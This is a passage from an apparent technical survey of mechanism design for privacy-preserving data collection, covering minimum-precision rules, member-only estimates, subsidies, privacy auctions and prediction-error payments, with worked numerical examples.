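Nobody seems to have tested the rule on people choosing noise. *On non-monetary incentives for the provision of public goods* (Chessa and Loiseau, 2017) applies it to public goods in general. A later version, *Enhancing voluntary contributions in a public goods economy*, notes that some charities already use such minimums and leaves an experimental test to future research. A laboratory experiment in *Mandatory minimum contributions, heterogeneous endowments and voluntary public-good provision* found that required minimums act partly as a norm. Because those minimums were mandatory, the experiment does not show how many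 people would withdraw.

### Users with different privacy costs

When users differ, the most reluctant one limits the minimum precision the analyst can require. Chessa and colleagues assume that users can be ranked, so that a more reluctant user has a higher marginal privacy cost at every precision. They prove that some minimum above the precision the most reluctant user would freely choose improves the estimate while keeping everyone participating. Their candidate for the best minimum makes the most reluctant user indifferent between reporting and withholding. If each user's privacy cost at precision λ is rᵢλᵖ and the largest rᵢ is less than p times the smallest, everyone reports at exactly that minimum. The minimum is then the same as it would be if all users were as reluctant as the most reluctant one.

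One of their simulations has five users with rᵢ equal to 1, 1.5, 2, 2.5 and 3. For p = 2, the candidate minimum is 0.248. The most reluctant user raises her precision from 0.130 to 0.248, while the most willing user lowers hers from 0.390 to 0.300 because she needs to contribute less. The variance falls by 12%, from 0.884 to 0.775. For five identical users, it would fall by 26%.

This example has a second equilibrium, although Chessa and colleagues state that the equilibrium is unique. If the most reluctant user withholds her data, the two most willing users add some precision to make up for her absence. If she then joined at 0.248, she would lose 0.184 in privacy and lower the variance by only 0.157, so she stays out, and the variance is 0.878. Lowering the minimum to 0.22 removes the second equilibrium, but the variance is then 0.82, only 7% lower than under free choice.

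They also conjecture that their minimum gives the largest possible improvement, but in this example a much stricter minimum can do better. At 0.69, there is an equilibrium in which only the two most willing users report and the variance is 0.72. This choice is risky because there is another equilibrium in which the most willing user reports alone and the variance is 1.26.

### Recruiting users before they choose their noise

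In many medical studies, people agree to take part first and release data later. Chessa and colleagues model this in two stages. Users first decide whether to join. After everyone sees who has joined, the members choose any precision at or above the minimum. The best minimum is the same as before and gives the same accuracy, so they conclude that telling users who else is taking part never improves the estimate.

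Without a minimum, that information discourages users from joining. A user who stays out knows that the members will add precision to compensate. If nine of the ten users have joined, they each choose a precision of 0.183, and the tenth has a lower total cost outside the study (0.606) than inside it (0.614). The same reasoning applies to smaller groups, so the only stable group has two members and a variance of 1.00, however many users the analyst invites. With a minimum between 0.183 and 0.223, all ten join, because the others would not raise their precision if one user left. The minimum therefore matters more in a study that recruits first, where it can cut the variance from 1.00 to 0.448.

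Recruiting users may also cost the analyst money. Suppose each user costs C, in the same units as the variance, and she minimises the variance plus nC. Chessa and colleagues' formula for the best number of users gives the largest m for which c(η*(m)) is at least C, where η*(m) is the best minimum precision for m users. With privacy cost λ² and C = 0.01, this gives 32 users and a total of 0.63. A direct calculation gives 13 users and a total of 0.54. The formula's answer is too high because it compares m users with m − 1 users at the same minimum precision, although the analyst could require more precision from the smaller group.

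### Sharing the estimate only with contributors

So far, a user who withholds her data still benefits from the estimate. Bassily and colleagues study groups that share the estimate only among their members, such as hospitals that pool records on a rare disease. Each of n users has one value with known variance σ². Members of a coalition S add Laplace noise to their values and receive the plain average. Everyone else has only her own value, whose variance as an estimate of the mean is σ². A member's total cost is

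σ²/|S| + (2/|S|²)Σ1/εⱼ² + cᵢ|S|^α εᵢ,

where |S| is the number of members, the sum is over all members, and cᵢ measures how much user i minds losing privacy.

The exponent α, between −1 and 1, describes how the privacy cost changes with the size of the group. Its value depends on what an attacker can observe. If the attacker sees each noisy report, α is 0, because local differential privacy limits what he can learn no matter how much other data he has. If the members use a cryptographic protocol that reveals only the combined result, each report is hidden among the others and α is −1. If any member might attack or leak data, each new member adds risk and α is positive.

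Bassily and colleagues compare three arrangements. Under central control, a designer chooses the members and each member's ε to minimise the total cost of all n users. Under free noise, users decide whether to join and choose their own ε. Under common noise, the designer sets one ε for everyone, and users decide only whether to join. Under free and common noise, the coalition must be stable, meaning that no member wants to leave and no outsider wants to join. The rates for free noise are the same if members can veto a newcomer whose joining would make someone leave.

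For large n, the variance changes with the number of users as follows.

| Privacy exponent | Central control | Free noise | Common noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 ≤ α < −1/2 | n^((2α−1)/3) | n^((2α+1)/3) | n^((2α−1)/3) |
| −1/2 ≤ α < 1/2 | n^((2α−1)/3) | constant | n^((2α−1)/3) |
| 1/2 ≤ α ≤ 1 | constant | constant | constant |

If an attacker sees only the combined result (α = −1), the variance falls as 1/n under central control and as n^(−1/3) under free noise. If the attacker sees each report (α = 0), the variance falls as n^(−1/3) under central control, while under free noise a larger population reduces it by at most a constant factor. When α is above 1/2, privacy costs rise so fast with group size that even the designer would form at most a small coalition.

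Under free noise, the price of stability relative to central control grows as n^(2/3) for α up to −1/2 and as n^((1−2α)/3) for α between −1/2 and 1/2. It is bounded for α above 1/2. These rates apply to both the total cost and the variance. Under common noise, the price of stability is bounded for every α.

### Free participation and free choice of noise

With common noise, users can still choose whether to participate, and the rates match those of central control. Bassily and colleagues conclude that most of the loss comes from letting users choose their own noise. Their formulas for a fixed group support this, since the loss would occur even if nobody could leave. In a coalition of k members, the designer would set εᵢ = (4/(k^(1+α)cᵢ))^(1/3), while a member choosing for herself would set εᵢ = (4/(k^(2+α)cᵢ))^(1/3), which is smaller by a factor of k^(1/3).

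For example, let σ² be 0.25, α be 0 and every cᵢ be 0.001. If everyone joins, the outcomes are:

| Users | ε under free noise | Variance | ε under common noise | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.74 | 0.039 | 3.42 | 0.0042 |
| 10,000 | 0.034 | 0.171 | 0.74 | 0.0004 |

Under free noise, members would rather rely on their own data once there are more than about 31,000 of them. Under common noise with 100 users, a member's total cost is 0.008, compared with 0.25 if she left, so she has no reason to leave.

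When users differ, a common noise level can make some of them prefer to leave. Bassily and colleagues give an example with α = 0 and σ² = 1, in which four users have cᵢ = 0.1 and a fifth has cᵢ = 0.4. The common ε with the lowest total cost is 1.71, but the fifth user would then leave, because her cost is 1.02 if she takes part and 1 if she doesn't. Lowering ε to 1.61 keeps her in and raises the total cost only from 3.05 to 3.06. The total is 3.67 when users choose their own noise and 2.96 when the designer sets a separate ε for each user. Common noise therefore avoids most of the loss from free choice in this example, although the fifth user gains almost nothing from taking part.

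The guarantee is weaker when privacy costs vary widely. For α below 1/2 and large n, Bassily and colleagues bound the price of stability under common noise by (c_max/c_min)^(2/3), where c_max and c_min are the largest and smallest possible values of cᵢ. The bound is 4 when c_max is 8 times c_min, and 100 when it is 1,000 times c_min. The designer also needs to know the average cᵢ to set ε well, but an error in that average has a limited effect because the best ε depends on its cube root.

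### Why the two rules recover such different amounts

A minimum precision lowers the variance by at most about a quarter in a large study, while common noise can make the variance fall faster as the number of users grows. The two models assume different privacy costs, but the results differ mainly because of what a user loses by withholding her data. In the model of Chessa and colleagues, she still benefits from everyone else's reports and loses only the small improvement from her own. With n users that improvement is 1/(n(n − 1)η), so in a large study she will accept very little extra privacy cost. In the coalition model she loses the whole estimate, and that loss does not shrink as the group grows.

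We can check this by changing only the access rule in the example with 100 users. If outsiders could also see the average, all 100 users would stay only if the common ε were at most about 0.60, and the variance at that limit would be 0.059. When outsiders can't see the average, the designer can set ε to 3.42, which reduces the variance to 0.0042.

Excluding outsiders would help in the original game too. Suppose the ten users with cost λ² have inherent noise of variance 1, and anyone who withholds her data has only her own value, for a total cost of 1. At the planner's precision of 0.368, each member's total cost is 0.407, so all ten accept it. An analyst who cares only about accuracy could demand a precision of up to about 0.945, for a variance of 0.106. The highest acceptable precision does not fall as the group grows, so the variance could again fall as 1/n. Bassily and colleagues get slower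 rates under central control because their designer also counts the members' loss of privacy.

The price of stability is based only on the best stable outcome, so it misses one drawback of exclusion. If nobody else has joined, a user who joins gives up privacy and learns nothing new. At a precision of 0.368, a user benefits from joining only if at least three others also join, so a study could fail for lack of its first few members. Exclusion is also impractical when the results have to be public. A hospital consortium can restrict an estimate to its members, but a medical study that publishes its findings cannot withhold them from patients who declined to take part.

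### Noise that protects competing firms

A party that sets the noise centrally may need to add some to get any data from firms that compete with each other. *Mechanism Design for Privacy-Preserving Information Sharing in Oligopoly Competition* (Liu and Rahimian, 2026) studies firms that sell the same product and choose how much to produce without knowing demand. Each firm has a noisy private signal of demand. A platform collects the signals, adds noise to each, combines them with its own signal and gives the resulting forecast only to the firms that contributed. The drawback of sharing, for a firm, is that its signal helps its rivals.

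With two identical firms and no signal from the platform, no amount of noise makes sharing an equilibrium. Noise hides a firm's signal from its rival, but it makes the forecast less useful to both. If the platform has its own signal, the forecast keeps some value even when the firms' reports are very noisy. The firms may then share without added noise if the platform's signal is precise enough, and otherwise they will share if enough noise is added.

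With three or more firms, the threat of exclusion can be enough to sustain full sharing, because a firm that stays out loses the signals of several rivals. Liu and Rahimian show that full sharing is then an equilibrium without added noise or a platform signal, provided that each firm's signal is precise enough, meaning that the ratio of its error variance to the variance of demand is below a threshold. Their formula gives a threshold of about 0.47 for three firms and 1.39 for ten, and it approaches 1.62 as the number of firms grows.

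They also require that joining be profitable no matter how many firms have already joined, which removes the risk that a coalition never starts. Once every firm takes part, more noise only reduces the combined surplus of firms and consumers, so the platform should add the least noise that achieves full participation. Even that amount can make the forecast so poor that the total surplus is lower than if no firm had shared.

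## Paying users for precision

An analyst who has to publish the estimate can pay users for precision instead of excluding those who withhold their data. Suppose she can verify how much noise each report contains, either because the database adds it or because users supply a cryptographic proof of how they added it, as Bassily and colleagues suggest. She still cannot see how much each user minds losing privacy.

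The simplest payment makes each user count the benefit to others. When the ten users with privacy cost λ² all report at the planner's precision of 0.368, a little more precision raises a user's privacy cost by 0.737 per unit and lowers the variance by 0.074 per unit. She counts only her own gain from the lower variance, although each of the nine other users gains just as much. A subsidy of 9 × 0.074 = 0.663 per unit of precision equals the gain to the others. Each user then sets 2λ = 1/(Σλ)² + 0.663 and chooses 0.368. She receives about 0.24, and the variance falls from 0.585 to 0.271.

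The ten subsidies add up to 2.44, and a flat bonus would cost less than half as much. A user saves at most 0.108 by adding more noise than the planner would, so a bonus slightly above that for any report with precision of at least 0.368 is enough to prevent it. But a user with privacy cost 2λ² would forgo the bonus and report almost nothing, while the subsidy would still lead her to report with precision 0.19.

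The users could also fund the subsidy themselves. If each paid a fee of 0.24, everyone would end up with the planner's total cost of 0.407. The fee would have to be compulsory, because a user could still do better by leaving.

### What the analyst must know

For a mean, the best rate is the same for all users, even if their privacy costs differ, because a unit of precision has the same effect whoever supplies it. The rate is (n − 1)f², where f is the variance at the social optimum. To set it, the analyst must know the number of users and the privacy costs of the group as a whole, but not which user has which cost. The subsidy still helps if she guesses the costs wrong. For example, if she assumes a privacy cost of λ² and the true cost is 2λ², the resulting subsidy of 0.663 lowers the variance from 0.737 to 0.458, while the best rate would lower it to 0.342.

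The analyst can avoid guessing users' privacy costs by announcing a payment formula instead of a rate. Suppose she pays each of the n users n − 1 times the amount by which that user's report lowers the variance. When a user changes how much noise to add, the user's total cost then changes by the same amount as the social cost, so the social optimum is an equilibrium whatever the privacy costs are. With ten users, each receives 0.271, slightly more than under the subsidy.

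An ascending price is another method that doesn't require the buyer to know the users' costs. In *The Price of Ignorance* (2026), which is about paying people to leave their data in a trained model, the buyer raises a single price and users decide how much to supply. If the buyer paid for precision this way, the price would rise until the reports reached a target variance. A user who foresees this knows that holding back will not make the estimate worse, because the price will rise until others supply the missing precision. The price must then cover her whole marginal privacy cost, 0.737 instead of 0.663. In a small group, she may hold back further to push the price up.

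In a regression, the rate depends on the user's features. For the three patients whose results determine a straight line, the best rates are 1.15 per unit for the 30- and 50-year-olds and 0.47 for the 40-year-old, whose report contains no information about the slope. *Understanding Federated Learning Through the Lens of Mechanism Design* (2026) sets a separate price for each pair of participants, equal to the marginal benefit one gets from the other's contribution. Such prices could also work for patients who want to know different things and therefore have no common estimation cost.

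All these amounts are in units of variance. To pay in euros, the analyst must know how many euros a more accurate estimate is worth to users, and she cannot infer this from the noise they choose. A user who cares twice as much about both privacy and accuracy chooses the same noise, but a given sum of money has half the effect on that user.

### Buying a target variance

In *Accuracy for Sale* (Cummings, Ligett and colleagues, 2014), an analyst with a fixed accuracy target offers a menu of variance levels, and each user names a price for each level. The prices can follow any pattern, so the analyst does not need to know the cost exponent. Users in this model care about money and privacy but not about the estimate, so the payments have to cover their entire privacy cost.

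Under GLS the precisions add, so a target variance of α requires a total precision of 1/α. The analyst buys one variance level from each user, choosing the combination that reaches this total at the lowest total quoted price. Suppose three users can each supply variance 2 or variance 1, and the target is 0.5. The total precision must be 2, but three reports with variance 2 provide only 1.5, so one user must supply variance 1 instead. If user A charges the least extra for this, the analyst buys variance 1 from A and variance 2 from the other two.

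| User | Price for variance 2 | Price for variance 1 | Variance bought | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 1 | 8 |
| B | 1 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| C | 1 | 6 | 2 | 3 |

Each user receives the amount that her presence saves the others. Without A, both B and C would have to supply variance 1, at a total cost of 10. With A, their total cost is 2, so A receives 8. Economists call this a Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) payment.

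A does best by quoting her true costs. Her gain is her payment minus her true cost. This gain equals the others' cost without her minus everyone's true cost with her. She cannot influence the first amount, and the analyst's rule minimises the second if she quotes her true costs. If she asked for 5 instead of 2 for the better report, the analyst would buy it from B, and A's gain would fall from 6 to 4. If B quoted 1.5 instead of 4 to win the contract for the better report, B's gain would fall from 4 to 2.

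The rule minimises the users' costs, not the analyst's spending. Here the analyst pays a total of 16 for reports that cost the users 4. With ten users of each kind and a target of 0.05, the analyst would still pay three times the users' costs.

Some users could also lose money, because the analyst buys a report from everyone. If the target were 1, any two users could meet it with their noisier reports, so each VCG payment would be zero even though each user bears a cost of 1. Cummings and colleagues therefore add an entrance reward, which must cover the most reluctant user's cost at her cheapest level. The analyst doesn't know that cost, and if privacy costs have no upper limit, no fixed reward is certain to be enough.

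The best combination is hard to compute, so they let the analyst assign users lotteries over variance levels, which turns the task into a linear program. They prove that the solution gives a lottery to at most one user. An unlucky draw can push the variance above the target, but if the available variance levels range from 1 to 10, 99 users are enough to keep the excess within 10%.

Under the menu, the analyst has to spread her purchases across sellers. *Signaling in Data Markets via Free Samples* (2026) finds that when she can buy any number of samples from each seller at a constant cost per sample, buying them all from one seller is approximately optimal. The regression game has the same pattern when privacy costs are linear.

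### The first auctions for privacy

*Selling Privacy at Auction* (Ghosh and Roth, 2010) introduced the idea of buying privacy in an auction. In its model, a hospital already holds a yes-or-no fact about each of n patients, such as whether she has an embarrassing condition. An analyst wants to know how many have it. Patient i loses vᵢε if the analyst uses her data with privacy level ε. She can lie about vᵢ but not about her condition.

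Ghosh and Roth first prove that, to estimate the count to within αn/4 with probability two thirds, the analyst must buy an ε of at least 1/(αn) from at least a fraction 1 − α of the n patients. For 1,000 patients and α = 0.1, that means an ε of at least 0.01 from at least 900 of them. Drawing a small random sample does not avoid this requirement, because everyone who might be sampled loses some privacy.

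Buying exactly that much is also enough, up to a constant factor in the error. The analyst buys from the 900 patients who ask for the least money, counts the cases among them, adds 50 for the missing 100 patients and adds Laplace noise of scale 100. The result is within 160 of the true count with probability at least two thirds. The analyst pays every seller the lowest price that any excluded patient would have accepted, so a seller cannot raise her payment by asking for more than she would accept. If vᵢ is spread evenly between €0 and €100, each seller gets about €0.90 and the analyst pays about €810 in total.

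A second auction starts from a fixed budget and buys as much accuracy as the budget allows. With €10,000, it would buy ε = 0.1 from 990 patients, and the error bound would fall from 160 to 16. Ghosh and Roth prove that both auctions are the best possible among honest auctions that buy the same ε from every seller at the same price.

### Setting weights, noise and payments together

Buying the same ε from every user is wasteful if some mind losing privacy much less than others. *Optimal and Differentially Private Data Acquisition* (Fallah, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2022) lets the privacy level, the weight and the payment vary between users. User i has a privacy cost cᵢεᵢ and reports her sensitivity cᵢ to a platform, which knows only the distribution of sensitivities. The platform minimises the variance of the estimated mean plus the total payments.

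Under central privacy, the platform publishes a weighted average plus one draw of Laplace noise with scale 1/η. User i, whose weight is wᵢ, gets the guarantee εᵢ = wᵢη, so a smaller weight gives her more privacy. Under local privacy, her guarantee depends only on the noise she adds herself, and generalized least squares (GLS) gives the best weights.

Suppose that 9,900 of 10,000 users accept an ε of at most 0.01 and the other 100 accept up to 1. The users' values lie between 0 and 1 and have variance 1/4.

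| Arrangement | Variance of the estimate |
|---|---|
| Central, using every user's full ε | 0.00069 |
| Central, ε of 0.01 for everyone | 0.00023 |
| Central, ε capped at 0.09 | 0.00021 |
| Local, GLS weights | 0.022 |

Using all the privacy that the 100 relaxed users would give up makes the central estimate worse, because it puts half the weight on 1% of the data. Fallah and colleagues cap such users' weights and prove that the resulting error is within a logarithmic factor of the best possible. *Limits of Personalizing Differential Privacy Budgets* (2026) describes such a cap as the best-known method, and as optimal when there are only two privacy levels.

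Local privacy raises the variance about a hundredfold in this example. The cautious users' reports are so noisy that they get only 1% of the weight, compared with 92% under the best central cap.

When the platform also chooses the privacy levels, it can partly make up for the accuracy lost under local privacy by buying more ε from fewer people. Suppose it knows that all 10,000 users have a sensitivity of 0.001. Under central privacy, it buys ε = 0.034 from everyone, and the variance is 0.00004. Under local privacy, it buys ε = 2.83 from about 1,330 users and nothing from the rest, and the variance is 0.00038. Buying ε = 0.74 from everyone would give about the same accuracy at almost twice the privacy cost. When cost is linear in ε, a few fairly precise reports cost less than many very noisy ones that give the same accuracy.

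If sensitivities are private, the platform must also make honesty worthwhile. A user who reports sensitivity c receives, on average,

t(c) = E[MSE] − VAR + cε(c) + ∫ ε(z)dz,

where MSE is the variance of the platform's estimate, VAR is the variance of her own value and the integral runs over all sensitivities above c. The term cε(c) covers her privacy cost. The integral is a premium for not pretending to be more sensitive, and the difference E[MSE] − VAR deducts what she gains from the better estimate. Honesty also requires that ε(c) never rise with c.

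Buying more precision from sensitive users is expensive because it raises the premium the platform pays to every less sensitive user. The platform therefore treats a sensitivity c as if it were c + F(c)/f(c), where F is the distribution function of sensitivities and f is the density. If sensitivities are uniform between 1 and 2, this "virtual cost" is 2c − 1, which is 3 for the most sensitive users. The platform gives users with higher virtual costs more privacy and gives their data less weight in the estimate.

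The deduction assumes that a user who stays out does not see the estimate. In the example with 10,000 users, it makes every payment negative, so each user would pay about 0.25 to join. The paper defines payments as nonnegative, but its formula allows negative ones. If users who stay out can also see the estimate, payments rise, but Fallah and colleagues show that the best privacy levels stay the same.

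They also prove that for any local linear estimator, some central one gives every user the same ε with no more variance. A very sensitive user may still get more privacy under the local arrangement, because the platform can drop her without affecting anyone else's privacy. Under central privacy, dropping her raises the other users' weights, which increases their privacy losses and payments, so the platform is less willing to drop her.

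In these auctions the buyer sets ε, but *Privacy as Commodity*, a 2026 paper on privacy auctions for federated learning, has participants report both their sensitivity and their ε. Its payments must therefore give them a reason to report both truthfully.

### When a privacy cost reveals the data

Fallah and colleagues assume that a user's privacy sensitivity is unrelated to her data. They suggest that users of Hu-manity.co, which pays people for medical information, know how much they value privacy before they learn their results. The assumption is harder to defend for a patient who already knows her diagnosis. Ghosh and Roth give the example of a woman who visits an oncologist and then asks a much higher price for her privacy, which by itself suggests the diagnosis.

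This correlation biases an estimate based on the cheapest sellers, and it also means that asking people for their prices already takes away some of their privacy. Ghosh and Roth prove that no auction can fully compensate people for this loss if privacy costs have no upper limit. For any useful estimate, the privacy losses of all the patients must add up to at least ln(4/3), or about 0.29. If everyone reported a cost of €1 million per unit of ε, the analyst would have to pay at least €288,000. But the total payment is also an output that could reveal people's costs, and under differential privacy, a total that is impossible for one set of reports must be impossible for all of them. Since reported costs can be arbitrarily high, every finite total is impossible for some set of reports, and therefore impossible even when everyone reports a cost of zero.

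Capping the costs that people may report avoids the contradiction but brings back the bias, because people whose costs exceed the cap don't take part. *Redrawing the Boundaries on Purchasing Data from Privacy-Sensitive Individuals* (Nissim, Vadhan and Xiao, 2014) shows that hiding the payments doesn't help either. An auction that makes honesty worthwhile, leaves nobody worse off and pays finite amounts still cannot distinguish a population in which everyone has the disease from one in which nobody does. Without the honesty condition, the analyst could pay people whatever they claim to lose, but everyone would then exaggerate.

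Each way around the theorem drops one of its assumptions. *Approximately Optimal Auctions for Selling Privacy when Costs are Correlated with Data* (Fleischer and Lyu, 2012) replaces the request for a price with a contract that lists a payment for each verified condition. A patient can only accept or refuse the contract. Her refusal reveals nothing about her health only if healthy and ill patients refuse at the same rate. For example, if healthy patients' costs are uniform between €0 and €10 and ill patients' costs are uniform between €0 and €50, offers of €8 and €40 would attract 80% of each group. To set these offers, the analyst must know both cost distributions accurately, which is difficult before studying the disease.

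The method in Ligett and Roth's *Take it or Leave it* (2012) does not require such knowledge. A surveyor approaches people at random and offers each a fixed payment. Ligett and Roth also change the model of privacy costs so that someone who refuses loses nothing from later computations on other people's data. They point out that under the earlier model, a person would suffer the same loss whether she accepted or refused, so she would accept any payment. Nissim and colleagues object that this method can still leave people with very high privacy costs worse off.

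Their own solution assumes that ill patients value privacy at least as much as healthy ones, and that people mind revealing their privacy cost only because it hints at illness. With a budget B and n patients, their mechanism leaves nobody worse off and makes honest reporting the best choice for everyone whose cost per unit of ε is at most B/(2εn). With €10,000, 1,000 patients and ε = 0.1, that limit is €50. Each patient whose cost exceeds the limit can add up to one to the error, so the method works only if there are few such patients.

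The bias is easier to correct than the loss of privacy. *Optimal Data Acquisition for Statistical Estimation* (Chen, Immorlica and colleagues, 2017) allows any correlation between costs and data, and minimises the worst-case error of an unbiased estimate within an expected budget. The analyst can buy expensive data with a lower probability and give it more weight. Suppose half the patients sell their data cheaply, and 10% of that half are ill, compared with 30% of the expensive half. If the analyst buys all the cheap data and a random quarter of the expensive data, 14% of the sample is ill on average. Counting each expensive patient four times brings the average estimate to the true 20%. *Prior-free Data Acquisition for Accurate Statistical Estimation* (2018) extends the approach to an analyst who does not know the distribution of costs, provided that people arrive in random order.

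This correction requires some chance of buying each person's data, so it fails if some people would not sell at any price. Most people in the survey that Chessa and colleagues cite said they would not sell, but the experiments with real data suggest that most of them would sell at some price.

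## When the analyst cannot see how much noise was added

To use subsidies, price menus, minimum-precision rules or GLS weights, the analyst must know how precise each report is. When users add the noise themselves, the analyst may have only their claims about how much they added.

### Declaring noise honestly

Suppose each user sends her report and declares its variance, and the analyst runs GLS with weights based on the declared variances. Once a user has chosen her noise, her declaration affects the weights but not her privacy. By Aitken's theorem, weights based on the true variances give the most accurate estimate. So if the others are honest, a user who only wants an accurate estimate gains nothing by lying. For the two patients whose reports have variances 1 and 9, the variance of the estimate rises from 0.9 to 2.5 if the noisier one also declares a variance of 1. The same weights are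 best for every coefficient, so honesty is a best reply even when users care about different coefficients.

There are other equilibria, though. GLS weights depend only on the ratios between declared precisions, so if everyone else overstates their precision fourfold, a user does best to overstate hers fourfold too. The ten users with privacy cost λ² would still report at precision 0.171, and the estimate would still have variance 0.585. But the analyst would calculate 0.146 and publish a margin of error half as wide as it should be. Users also have to know their own variance, and a patient who answers from memory probably doesn't.

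*Linear Regression from Strategic Data Sources* calls it "an important open question" whether any estimator leads users to report their precision truthfully, at least in equilibrium. The argument above seems to show that GLS does so in that paper's own game, because users report their precision after fixing their noise and the classical theorem then applies. The difficulty starts when the analyst uses the reported precisions for anything other than efficient weighting.

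One such use is a perturbed estimator. In the example with privacy costs λ^1.01 and λ^20, suppose the analyst adds a weight of 0.11 to the reluctant user's report. That user can declare a precision of about 0.04 instead of 0.15, which restores her GLS weight. Both users prefer that weight once the noise is fixed. The extra incentive then disappears, and the variance rises from 0.965 back to 0.996. Weights fixed in advance avoid this because they do not depend on what users declare.

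Minimum-precision rules fail in a similar way. With ten users and a minimum precision of 0.223, a user who declares 0.223 but reports at 0.171 lowers her total cost from 0.498 to 0.491. If all ten do this, the variance returns to 0.585, the same as with no minimum.

Subsidies do worst when the analyst cannot see the noise. Suppose the analyst pays the planner's rate of 0.663 per unit of declared precision, and inherent noise has variance 1, so nobody can credibly claim a precision above 1. All ten users claim a precision of 1 but still report with a precision of 0.171. The analyst pays 6.63 instead of 2.44, and the estimate is no better than without a subsidy.

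### Paying by prediction error

An analyst can avoid asking about noise by looking at how far each report lies from where the other reports suggest it should be. Cai, Daskalakis and Papadimitriou (2014), in *Optimum Statistical Estimation with Strategic Data Sources*, pay user i

a − b(ỹᵢ − ŷ₋ᵢ)²,

where ŷ₋ᵢ is the prediction of her report from everyone else's data, and the analyst chooses the constants a and b. Their users are workers who reduce the variance of their answers by making an effort, but the same reasoning applies if we replace the cost of effort with the cost of lost privacy.

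The gap between report and prediction has two sources, the user's own error and the error in the prediction. If the errors are independent and average zero, their product also averages zero, and the expected squared gap is

1/λᵢ + V₋ᵢ,

where V₋ᵢ is the variance of the prediction. The user has no influence on V₋ᵢ. She therefore minimises c(λᵢ) + b/λᵢ, which gives

c′(λᵢ) = b/λᵢ².

The analyst sets λᵢ through b, even though she never sees it. User i's best choice is the same whatever the other users do, so it is a dominant strategy. This holds even for privacy costs that are linear in ε, which caused multiple equilibria under GLS. There is only one best choice because a cost of the form rλᵖ is convex in the report's variance for any positive p, and the expected penalty is linear in that variance.

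Suppose the analyst wants the ten users with cost λ² to report at the planner's precision of 0.368, and the users care only about money and privacy. The analyst sets b = 2 × 0.368³ = 0.1. Each user's report has variance 2.71 and the average of the other nine has variance 0.30, so the expected penalty is 0.302. Adding the privacy cost of 0.136 gives a = 0.437. Each user then receives 0.136 on average, which equals her privacy cost, and the analyst pays 1.36 on average across all ten. If users also valued the estimate, which here is the plain average, b = 0.09 would be enough.

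Cai and colleagues prove that the sum of estimation error and payments is as low as if the analyst could dictate everyone's effort and reimburse only its cost. Finding the best effort levels can be computationally hard when the analyst also chooses which feature values to ask about, since a special case is NP-hard. But the analyst can use the payments to implement any approximate solution, with no loss beyond that of the approximation.

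The result assumes that the analyst knows each user's cost function, which is needed to set b and a. If one user's cost is really 2λ², she would choose a precision of 0.292, lose 0.171 in privacy and receive only 0.065, so she would decline to take part. Users must also accept the risk of a negative payment, which means they owe the analyst money. In this example, that happens about 23% of the time with normally distributed noise.

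A more serious problem for private data is that the rule rewards users for reporting a typical value instead of their own. The model assumes that a worker draws an estimate centred on the truth and chooses only its variance, but a patient can report any number. If she reports a typical result she has read in a source whose error has variance 0.25, her expected penalty is 0.055. She keeps 0.382 without revealing anything about herself, whereas an honest user breaks even. Prediction-error payments therefore suit sensors and paid annotators better than patients who roughly know the average.

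### Several analysts buying the same data

With one analyst, these payments make the outcome largely predictable. *Competitive Statistical Estimation with Strategic Data Sources* (Westenbroek, Dong and colleagues, 2019) studies what happens when several analysts offer such payments to the same users. Each user produces one report and sends it to every analyst. Its precision depends only on the sum of the analysts' multipliers b, so all the analysts get data of the same quality, regardless of who pays for it.

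If there is no limit on users' effort, the analysts' game has either infinitely many equilibria or none. When equilibria exist, they all have the same multipliers and the same noise, but the constants a differ. Only the total of these constants matters to a user, and the model does not determine how the analysts divide it. In the extreme case, one analyst pays for everything and the others get the data free. If effort has an upper limit, there are always infinitely many equilibria, and the noise may also differ between them.

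The analysts also tend to buy too much precision. Westenbroek, Dong and colleagues (2017) prove this in *Statistical Estimation with Strategic Data Sources in Competitive Settings* for users whose standard deviation falls exponentially with effort. Suppose analyst A increases her multiplier for one user. That user's report improves, which also improves analyst B's predictions of everyone else's reports. The other users then expect smaller penalties from B, so A can lower the constants she pays them. Part of A's benefit therefore comes from money that B has already committed.

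For a mean we can work out the size of this effect. If M analysts take the plain average of n users' reports and do not mind one another's success, the equilibrium condition in the 2019 paper gives each analyst a multiplier of

b = (1/n²) × (n − 1)/(n − M).

The efficient multiplier is 1/n². With ten users whose privacy cost is λ² and two analysts, each user reports at precision 0.224, only slightly more than the efficient 0.215. With nine analysts, precision is 0.74 instead of 0.36, and the total cost to everyone is 76% higher. With ten analysts, no equilibrium exists, because each analyst's best multiplier always exceeds the one the others are responding to.

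A market with nine buyers and ten patients is unrealistic. With a thousand users and five analysts, the multipliers are only 0.4% too high. In a large market, the dispute over who pays is more likely to cause difficulty in practice.

Once a user has made the effort of measuring something, she gains nothing by giving one buyer a worse copy, unless she worries about privacy. In that case, she may well send a noisier version to an analyst she distrusts. Westenbroek and colleagues assume that users do not care who receives their data, and leave the case where they do for later work.

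### Paying for agreement with the majority

Wang, Ying and Zhang (2016), in *The Value of Privacy*, study the minimum an untrusted analyst must pay for a report of yes-or-no data at privacy level ε. The analyst wants to learn whether something is true, such as whether a new technology is worth having. Each user holds a private opinion that is correct with probability θ, and the opinions are independent given the truth. A user may randomize her answer or decline to take part. Everyone knows the privacy cost function g(ε), and payments to users cannot be negative.

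Wang and colleagues prove that in any equilibrium, a user either sends a report that contains no information about her opinion or flips her answer with the same probability whether her opinion is yes or no, as in Warner's survey method. In the second case, a report at privacy level ε matches her opinion with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε).

Imagine first that the analyst already knows the fact, that both possibilities were equally likely beforehand, and that she pays K for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong one. The probability that the report is correct is

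(1 − θ) + (2θ − 1)e^ε/(1 + e^ε).

A user raises ε until K times the slope of this probability equals g′(ε). To make her stop at a given ε, the analyst must set

K = g′(ε)(1 + e^ε)²/[(2θ − 1)e^ε].

The expected payment is K times the probability of a correct answer. Wang and colleagues prove that no rule with nonnegative payments can obtain the same ε with a lower expected payment.

With θ = 0.8, a privacy cost of €1 per unit of ε and a target of ε = 1, K is €8.48 and the expected payment is €5.41, more than five times the privacy cost. Most of this is wasted, since a user who reported the result of a coin toss would still collect €4.24 on average. In the scheme of Cai and colleagues, the analyst recovers this surplus by allowing negative payments. If opinions are less reliable, the minimum expected payment rises, reaching €13.89 at θ = 0.6.

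A real analyst doesn't know the fact, so she pays each user for agreeing with the majority of the others. Since the majority is sometimes wrong, she has to pay more for each match. In the example, the expected payment is €8.04 with ten users, but with a hundred it is within €0.03 of the minimum. The excess shrinks exponentially as the number of users grows. If the analyst has a fixed accuracy target, the total payment exceeds the minimum by at most one user's payment.

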